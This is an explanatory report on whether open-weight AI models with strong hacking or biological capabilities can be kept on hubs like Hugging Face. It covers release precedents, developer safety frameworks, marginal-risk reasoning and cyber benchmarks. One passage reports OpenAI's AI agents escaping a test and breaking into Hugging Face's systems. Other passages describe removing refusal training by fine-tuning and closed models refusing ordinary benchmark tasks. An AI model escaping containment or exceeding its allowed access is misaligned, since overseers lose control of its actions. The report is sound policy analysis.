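# Whether AI models with dangerous capabilities can be kept on Hugging Face and other public hubs

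## What publishing a model on a public hub involves

A model hub is a website that stores AI models and lets other people download them. The best known is Hugging Face, where companies, universities and hobbyists post their models, mostly for free. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machines, and nobody else has to know what they use it for. This isn't a concern for the great majority of models, but it became pressing in 2026, when AI companies restricted access to some of their strongest models because of how well they could hack, and downloadable models were not far behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, puts the lag at four to seven months.

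### Weights, copies and licences

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that applies them to text. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the program and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output, so whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. The weights fit in a set of files, which are easy to copy.

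A model is open-weight if its developer publishes those files, and closed if the developer keeps them and lets people send requests to its own computers, as with ChatGPT and Claude. Many companies sell access to a model on their own servers and also give its weights away. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source", since a developer can publish weights but withhold the training data and code, or set conditions on how people use the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes open-weight AI from Open Source AI.

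People who have a model's weights can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of chosen examples. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, and someone else might use the same procedure to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. People who fine-tune a model often publish only an adapter, a small extra file that modifies the original model when the two run together. Others merge two models into one, or use quantization, which stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

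Hubs hold vast numbers of these derivatives. In March, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) listed more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, or over 200,000 counting every model with a Qwen tag. A later edition, which Constellation Research quotes, lists 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. Rai (2026) reported more than 300,000 in Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. These totals presumably rest on different counting rules. The exact number matters less than the fact that a popular model's derivatives sit under other people's accounts, where the original developer cannot edit or delete them.

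A licence sets the legal terms for all this copying. Some licences are very permissive, while others contain conditions, which tend to concern money. Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, has its own licence, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced the same day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). It requires a business that sells access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once the business and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over twelve months. Such a term can bind a cloud company that has lawyers and assets, but it places no technical restriction on the files, which run whether or not the user has read the licence.

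### The hubs

Hugging Face has been the world's main place for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 2.2 billion downloads. In 2025 it reported 13 million users and a little over 2 million models. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it in September 2026. Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site had more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and that more than 200,000 companies used it.

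Each model on the site has a page, called a repository, with the weight files, a description by the uploader (the model card), the licence and a discussion board. The page can also offer commands for loading the model into more than a dozen programs, so a user with suitable hardware needs to paste only a line or two. An uploader may gate the repository, which restricts the files to users who accept conditions or whom the uploader approves.

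Hugging Face found that about half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. People mostly download small models. The median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights, while Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many. A rule for the most capable models would therefore apply to only a few of the three million, although that number could grow quickly because popular models have so many derivatives.

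Alibaba and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started ModelScope, which EHangzhou's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) describes as China's largest hub. By March 2026 it had 25 million users and 170,000 models, including Western ones such as those of the French company Mistral, according to figures from Alibaba's cloud business in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). That was more users than Hugging Face reported that September and about a seventeenth as many models, though the two sites may count users differently.

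GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, also hosts many open AI projects. OpenRouter, often mentioned alongside such sites, instead passes a user's requests to companies that already have a model running.

Developers often post a model on several sites. The model card for Kimi K3, for example, links to Moonshot's pages on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. If one hub removes a model, it may still be available elsewhere.

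### What a developer gives up

A company that runs a closed model sees every request. It can look for patterns of abuse, ban users, and use classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) to block some of the traffic. When somebody discovers a jailbreak, a form of words that gets past the safeguards, the company can fix it for everyone by changing its own servers. As a last resort, it can switch the model off.

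Moonshot ran into such measures when it compared Kimi K3 with its closed rivals. One of its in-house coding tests has 80 tasks, some of them on cybersecurity. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports in a footnote that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused one task and went into "fallback" on 13, apparently meaning that a weaker model took over. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten tasks because of its cyber safeguards. These were ordinary benchmark runs, so the figures give some idea of how much such safeguards interfere with legitimate work.

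Nearly all of this depends on requests passing through the developer's machines. When people run a downloaded copy, the developer doesn't receive their requests, so it can't monitor or filter them, and there is no account to ban. The developer can still publish an improved version, but nobody has to switch to it. It can also delete the repository, but existing copies will keep working. As AISI put it, "Once open weight models are released, these options are lost permanently."

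One safeguard is included when someone downloads a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and the effects of that training are stored in the weights, but anyone who has the weights can easily undo it. AISI's testers did not need to undo it in V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model occasionally refused their hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, and the testers got past these refusals by trying again a few times.

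The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in *Public Safety* (2024) that people with direct access to a model's weights can remove content filters and blocklists. It granted that people may also get around the safeguards on closed models. The operator of a closed model can respond after a jailbreak, but the publisher of an open model cannot, which is why the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, stressed in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after its release.

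A developer that publishes a prominent model has hardly any time to change its mind. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it through OpenRouter. According to Hugging Face, interest in open models generally peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer that finds a problem in the second month and deletes the page will mostly be blocking people who come to the model late.

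The permanence is also a large part of why people want open weights. One benefit AISI lists is that a provider cannot alter or retire a model once somebody else is using it. Users can also keep all their data in-house, pay only for computing, and do safety research that requires looking inside the model. But a criminal group can rely on keeping an open-weight model just as a hospital can, and no one has found a way to publish weights that gives hospitals this assurance without also giving it to criminals.

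### What it takes to run a very large model

The size of the most capable models might keep most people from using them. Kimi K3 is a good test case because Moonshot describes it as the first open model in the three-trillion-weight class. It has 2.8 trillion weights, divided among 896 "experts", or sub-networks. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses only 16 experts, or about 104 billion weights. This reduces computation but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them available.

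The download is correspondingly large, at about 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Moonshot stores most of the weights at four bits, or half a byte, each. The whole model would take 1.4 terabytes at that size, but some parts are stored at higher precision. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives a standard recipe that uses eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and even then the model "can barely fit" in a single server. With the earlier B200 chip, it takes at least sixteen. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, in a passage quoted by the cloud company Spheron, but that advice is presumably meant for a business with many customers.

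But a user can rent the machine. On July 28, the day after the release, the cloud company Hyperstack ran the full model on 32 rented H100s, an older Nvidia chip that the official recipe doesn't cover. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, and the rental cost $64 an hour. Hyperstack sells these rentals, so it has an incentive to make the job look easy, and the eleven minutes almost certainly exclude an engineer's preparation. Still, a criminal business or an intelligence service could easily afford the $2,560 that forty hours would cost at that price, though it would be a lot for a curious teenager.

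Having another company run the model is even cheaper. Most of the seven companies on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Customers' requests still pass through the company running the model, which could monitor and filter them, but Moonshot no longer controls whether it does.

Unsloth, a group that specialises in compressing models, published several compressed versions of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, the smallest takes up 594 gigabytes and needs about 610 gigabytes of memory, which a high-end desktop workstation can provide, as can a Mac Studio connected to a second device. A machine with less memory can run it by reading the weights from disk, but much more slowly. In a demonstration on the model's page, Unsloth ran this version on four B200 chips at 36 tokens a second, faster than most people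 read.

Compression damages the model, though it isn't clear how much. Unsloth checked how often each compressed copy's top choice for the next token matches the original's. The 594-gigabyte copy agrees about 79% of the time, and an 861-gigabyte one about 90%. Agreement is only an indirect measure of skill. Many disagreements will be harmless choices between synonyms, but a few bad ones could derail a task that runs to thousands of steps. A user on the same page asked for proper benchmarks of the compressed versions for roughly this reason. The damage also depends heavily on how well the compression is done. A slightly larger copy by someone else scored 21 times worse than Unsloth's on perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. But once one competent group has published a good small copy, everyone can download it.

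People with only a laptop and no budget can't run a large model, but anyone willing to spend a few thousand dollars can. Heavy use is expensive for everyone.

### Security-relevant abilities

A model's ability is security-relevant if someone with hostile aims could use it to cause serious harm that would otherwise be impossible or much harder for them to cause. Most of a model's abilities don't meet this definition and don't matter when deciding whether to publish it.

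The central example in cybersecurity is finding a flaw in software and then writing an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to make a system do something its owner did not allow. Suppose a model reads a mail server's source code and finds that an overlong address gets written past the memory set aside for it. A defender can use that finding to repair the server, but an attacker can have the model write a program that sends such an address and takes control of the machine. By the time of WNYC's 2026 radio report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the most advanced closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had started to get good at both steps. Since defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw, a developer cannot leave out the ability to find flaws without also taking it from defenders.

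The biological example is a model that gives someone without laboratory training substantial help in making a weapon, by explaining how to produce a dangerous pathogen and working out what went wrong when an attempt fails. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* discusses models that give amateurs this kind of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its author worries even more about a later danger, the loss of human control over far more powerful AI, and sees faster safety research and greater public awareness of what AI can do as benefits of open weights. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. A mistaken release could therefore do more lasting harm in biology, even if fewer people tried to exploit it.

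## How release norms have been set

Each developer decides for itself which AI models are too dangerous to publish, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that developers have "no shared standards to guide them". Most large developers have their own written policies, which draw on a handful of earlier cases in which someone tried to withhold a model. Binding law covers only part of the question.

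### GPT-2, LLaMA and the NTIA's advice

OpenAI set the first well-known precedent on February 14, 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights and wrote unusually coherent English for its time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam, so it first published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. OpenAI called this a staged release. The company and outside researchers had time between versions to look for misuse.

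Irene Solaiman and colleagues at OpenAI described the results of GPT-2's staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). In a survey at Cornell University, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. A detector that OpenAI built recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company had found no strong evidence of misuse, which was reassuring but limited evidence of safety, because people who use a model to write spam have no reason to announce it and OpenAI had withheld the version that worried it most.

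By then, though, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had released their own 1.5-billion-parameter replica of GPT-2. They published it in August 2019, after training it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI's caution had delayed public access to a model of that size by about six months.

Meta tried a different kind of restriction in February 2023 with LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the files, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but it couldn't recall the copies. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest model running on a laptop, and a Stanford group had fine-tuned it into a chatbot for less than $600. Nothing catastrophic followed, and in July Meta published the next generation,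 Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. The leak shows the risk of giving weights even to vetted users, since any one of them can end the restriction by sharing a copy.

In October 2023, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) for advice on open weights. In its July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended against restricting the open-weight models then available. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for future models. It proposed that the government collect evidence about risks, compare it with thresholds, and prepare to act if a model crossed them. The NTIA left the thresholds for later work, so a developer with a borderline model could use the report to think through the problem but not to decide whether to publish.

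### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI intends these levels to address harm on the scale of thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions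 of dollars in economic losses. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before anyone outside the company gets it, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats publishing weights as a new deployment that can require fresh testing, and it says testers should fine-tune a model if its weights will be released. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 for extra safety tests. The framework does not explicitly ban publishing the weights of a model rated High. But the safeguards it lists against malicious users are refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals and run the model without the monitoring or access limits. In practice, then, OpenAI probably can't openly release a High model under the framework unless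 someone invents a safeguard that still works after download.

Under the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta first tests a model on simple hacking puzzles, in which it has to break into a single machine or solve a self-contained challenge. The model gets ten attempts at each puzzle. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk "moderate or lower" and tests no further. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the model High and holds back the deployment until harder tests are done. Meta confirms the High rating if the model, for instance, completes one realistic attack on a corporate network without setting off standard alarms, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

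Meta tests a model for dangerous capabilities differently depending on how it plans to release it. If Meta will run the model on its own servers, it gives the model tools and tests it against users who try to jailbreak it. If it plans to release the weights, it also trains the model on the dangerous skill to estimate the most that outsiders could get it to do. The same model could therefore pass the tests for a hosted service but fail those for an open-weight release, which seems right because outsiders can do much more with a model when they have its files.

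The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has no separate threshold for open weights. Google tests for "critical capability levels", one of which covers substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks. A model that reaches this level needs stronger protection against theft of its weights and a written safety case, which company governance bodies review before release. Posting the weights on a public hub would defeat the protection against theft, so this level presumably rules out open release too.

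In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for developers in 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" beyond which a developer should suspend deployment or development. The framework is voluntary. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, one of the most capable Chinese open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Graham Webster of Stanford notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber or biological misuse.

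| Framework | What testers measure for cyber | Level that blocks open release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Ability to automate attacks or the exploitation of flaws, including after fine-tuning | High, unless safeguards are sufficient | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
| Meta, April 2026 | Success at hacking puzzles, then on realistic networks and software, including after fine-tuning | High, unless mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |
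| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Substantial help with high-impact attacks | Critical capability level, by implication | Company governance bodies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | Capability and threat scenarios, against yellow and red lines | Red line | The developer that adopts the framework |

In every case, the people who decide are inside an organisation that may want to publish, and they can change the rules. The first version of Meta's rules, from February 2025, had "Do not release" for High models and "Stop" for Critical ones. The 2026 version replaces these with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". It also lowers the threshold for High. A model used to qualify only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and now it qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one.

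The effect of the softer wording on open-weight releases depends on what Meta accepts as a mitigation. In its framework's biology example, a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a test of questions that could help someone make a biological weapon, and at least 40% of the time when the questioner uses typical tricks to get around its safeguards. Those thresholds might be useful for a service that also has monitoring, but they would be almost meaningless for an open-weight model because users can retrain it. Meta does promise to test open releases against people who can retrain them, and if it does so strictly, a model rated High will have great difficulty qualifying.

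In August 2026, Meta announced plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market (Fortune, 2026). When it later released version 1.3 as a service, it had not decided whether to publish those weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

OpenAI's framework has come under similar pressure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI's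 *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, then classified the new model Astra as the company's first at the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI could still switch Astra off if the revision proved to be a mistake, because it had not published the model's weights.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Most arguments about these thresholds turn on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people could already do. As a formula:

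Marginal risk = [P(harm with the release) − P(harm without it)] × severity

The NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, which is how much releasing them changes the probability and severity of harm compared with not releasing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). If a model explains how to write a phishing email, but many websites already explain it just as well, withholding the model prevents no harm. Marginal risk can even be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

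A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what would exist without it, and that baseline changes every time somebody publishes a model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance each year of a cyberattack that does $10 billion in damage. Five developers publish models one after another, each slightly better at hacking than the last, and each model raises the chance by one percentage point. Every developer follows the rule that a model can be published if its marginal risk is below $150 million a year in expected damage. Each model adds $100 million, so all five meet the rule, but together they raise the yearly chance of an attack to 7% and the expected damage from $200 million to $700 million a year.

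| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Marginal risk per year | Total added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 3% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Second | 3% | 4% | $100 million | $200 million |
| Third | 4% | 5% | $100 million | $300 million |
| Fourth | 5% | 6% | $100 million | $400 million |
| Fifth | 6% | 7% | $100 million | $500 million |

Although every developer obeys the rule, the total added risk ends up at more than three times the limit. This ratchet effect cannot be reversed, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models to lower the starting point.

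One remedy is to compare every release with a baseline from a fixed date. In the example, a limit of $150 million above the original 2% would have stopped the second release. OpenAI does something like this for biological weapons, comparing a model's help to novices with that of the tools available in 2021. Meta, too, asks whether an attack has become much cheaper or faster than it would be without advanced AI. But Meta's definition of an uplift study, which compares people attempting a task with and without the model, lets the group without it use existing AI models. As those models improve, a new one will appear to add less, even if both groups are far more dangerous than they would have been a few years earlier.

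A fixed date also has a problem. By the fifth release in the example, the total is $500 million, but the fifth developer can prevent only $100 million of it by holding back. It may prevent even less, because another developer might publish an equivalent model anyway. If there is a 90% chance of that, the fifth developer's expected marginal risk falls to $10 million. This is the usual argument against asking a single company or country to stop publishing, and the copy of GPT-2 from Brown shows that it should be taken seriously.

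The reply has limits. A rival usually publishes later, so holding back still reduces risk in the meantime. If the rival is certain to publish but will take six months, the delay avoids half a year of added risk, or $50 million in the example, and gives defenders time to repair software. The reply also holds only if the rival's model is as dangerous, which has to be tested, not assumed. And the reasoning can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each expect the other to publish, both calculate a marginal risk near zero and publish, and the chance of an attack rises by a full percentage point that neither has counted.

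OpenAI's framework says that if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, that it announces the change publicly, and that its safeguards stay stronger than the other company's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would do little to limit OpenAI if the other company published its model's weights, since almost any safeguard is stronger than one that users can remove.

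The marginal figure correctly measures what a single developer's choice changes, as long as it includes timing and the effect on other developers. Anyone who sets a rule for many developers, such as a government or a large hub, should look at the total, because the rule can change what all of them do.

### The dispute of 2026

These arguments became a public dispute in July 2026. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, which seemed more plausible after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. On July 24, Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted an open letter against such restrictions. He later described the letter as coauthored, and according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft shepherded it.

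The original version of NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had 25 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified copies are hard to trace, but they opposed prohibition. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They also described a few closed providers as single points of failure that could be breached. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, and the list in Microsoft's version (2026) included OpenAI and Google.

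Anthropic, which had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted users, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had ever sought a ban on open weights. He wrote that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless as a safety measure because cyberattackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He said the testing would have to be global and include China to work, and thought China might agree because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

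Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim about defenders. He thought broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Neither side settled this with data. In the meantime, the signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wanted tests before release. Past releases partly support the signatories, since the harms that people feared from GPT-2 and LLaMA mostly did not appear. But restricting open weights only after a demonstrated harm may be too late, because thousands of people could already have the files.

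The next intervention came from OpenAI, which had signed the letter. On August 17, its president, Brockman, warned in *The Defender's Window* that several open-weight models had cyber skills "only a few months behind the frontier". He expected an unnamed model due at the end of the month to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies it from a link in his post as GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai was holding back for about two weeks of safety checks. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag supports Brockman's first claim. He offered no measurements for the second, though he had an example of what such skills could do. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own AI agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems using unknown software flaws and leaked passwords.

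Brockman urged companies to use AI to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers did, and said that OpenAI had been giving its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. He did not ask for a ban. His position is compatible with the letter, since one can oppose a ban and still expect trouble from what people publish. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI likewise rejects both unrestricted release and limiting advanced cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations.

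All of these companies stood to gain from the policies they favoured. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open-weight models. Forlini (2026) added in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that these users could replace big customers like OpenAI and Anthropic if those companies built their own chips. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion also gave it a direct interest in what hubs may host. Replit, a coding company that signed, builds its product on other companies' models and benefits when they are cheap. Its president openly welcomed the price pressure from China.

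OpenAI had interests on both sides. It sells closed models that compete with the free ones, and Brockman's advice to defenders featured OpenAI's security tools, although he said that competitors' tools would also work. Forlini observed that OpenAI also had reason to fear a government that decides which models can be sold. In June the administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

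Anthropic depends on selling access to closed models and was preparing to list on the stock market. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as the only company defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depended on. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield US companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. He did support tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on training models with rivals' outputs, both of which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

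A company can publish weights to weaken its competitors. In October 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed the board to propose releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wanted to act before the rival company Stability did, and expected the release to discourage others from publishing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. Willison (2026) reproduced the email, which became public in a lawsuit.

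## Measuring how dangerous a downloadable model is

A release threshold is only useful if evaluators can tell whether a model is above or below it. They mostly measure hacking ability by giving models tasks and counting how many they complete. The results from 2026 can look contradictory, mostly because of differences in what each test requires and how testers score it. In August, Z.ai reported that its open-weight model GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the best American models on one test, CyberGym, but trailed far behind them on another, ExploitBench. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that GLM-5.3 scored 4% on ExploitBench, then 52% after the institute changed some settings.

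### From finding a flaw to attacking a network

CyberGym tests models on flaws that programmers have already found and fixed in real software. The model usually gets the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes this as a test of finding known vulnerabilities. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says it measures something other than finding a vulnerability, which seems right, since the description tells the model what to look for.

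Triggering a crash is also very different from discovering a flaw that matters. According to noze, the paper that introduced CyberGym reported 759 raw crashes. Manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, about one for every 84 crashes.

ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, tests the next stage. It has 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and, as Anthropic notes, in many other programs, including Edge and Slack. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 along with the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A program then checks for 16 capabilities, or "flags". The easiest involve reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and the hardest is arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can run whatever code they like. The score is the share of all flags that the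 model captures:

Score = flags captured ÷ (16 flags × 41 flaws)

Because of this partial credit, a model that captured five flags on every flaw would score 31% without completing a single exploit.

A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Experts plant flaws in the network, and the model has to get from one machine to the next until it reaches a goal. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether the model can break in.

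### AISI's July study

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two quite different measurements. The first used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as exploiting a website or breaking weak cryptography. AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

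Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well on these tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as the best closed models of four months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

For the second measurement, AISI ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but got no further, so it finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. The headline figure therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, which must have lagged by at least seven months on this test.

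AISI gave the ranges less weight because it has only a few of them. It also couldn't tell why models stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the hacking skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long plan. This matters for a release decision because a user might fix poor planning with better software around the model, while adding a missing skill would probably take more training.

In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The lag has probably shortened since then, but the old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models.

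The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so a user's actual costs could differ.

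Low prices matter because an attacker can try again. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Somebody could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If those runs were independent, a model that succeeded in only 2% of runs would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. But runs of the same model are not really independent. If it gets stuck at the same step every time, 71 runs are hardly better than one.

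### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, tested GLM-5.2 in the same period on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, all closed models. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to Opus 4.6, which agrees with AISI's result on short tasks, though the two institutes used different tests.

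The institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it partial credit. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. The Decoder noted that GLM-5.2 had also failed to complete an exploit.

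On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while two closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. That single success is much more worrying than the average, because an attacker needs only one run to work. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

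GLM-5.3 followed on August 14. Z.ai reported that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit-writing tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

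These results are compatible because GLM-5.3 had caught up at triggering flaws described to it, but not at turning flaws into working exploits. Three models also scored less than a point apart on CyberGym, so the test may no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so part of its score may come from practice on similar tasks.

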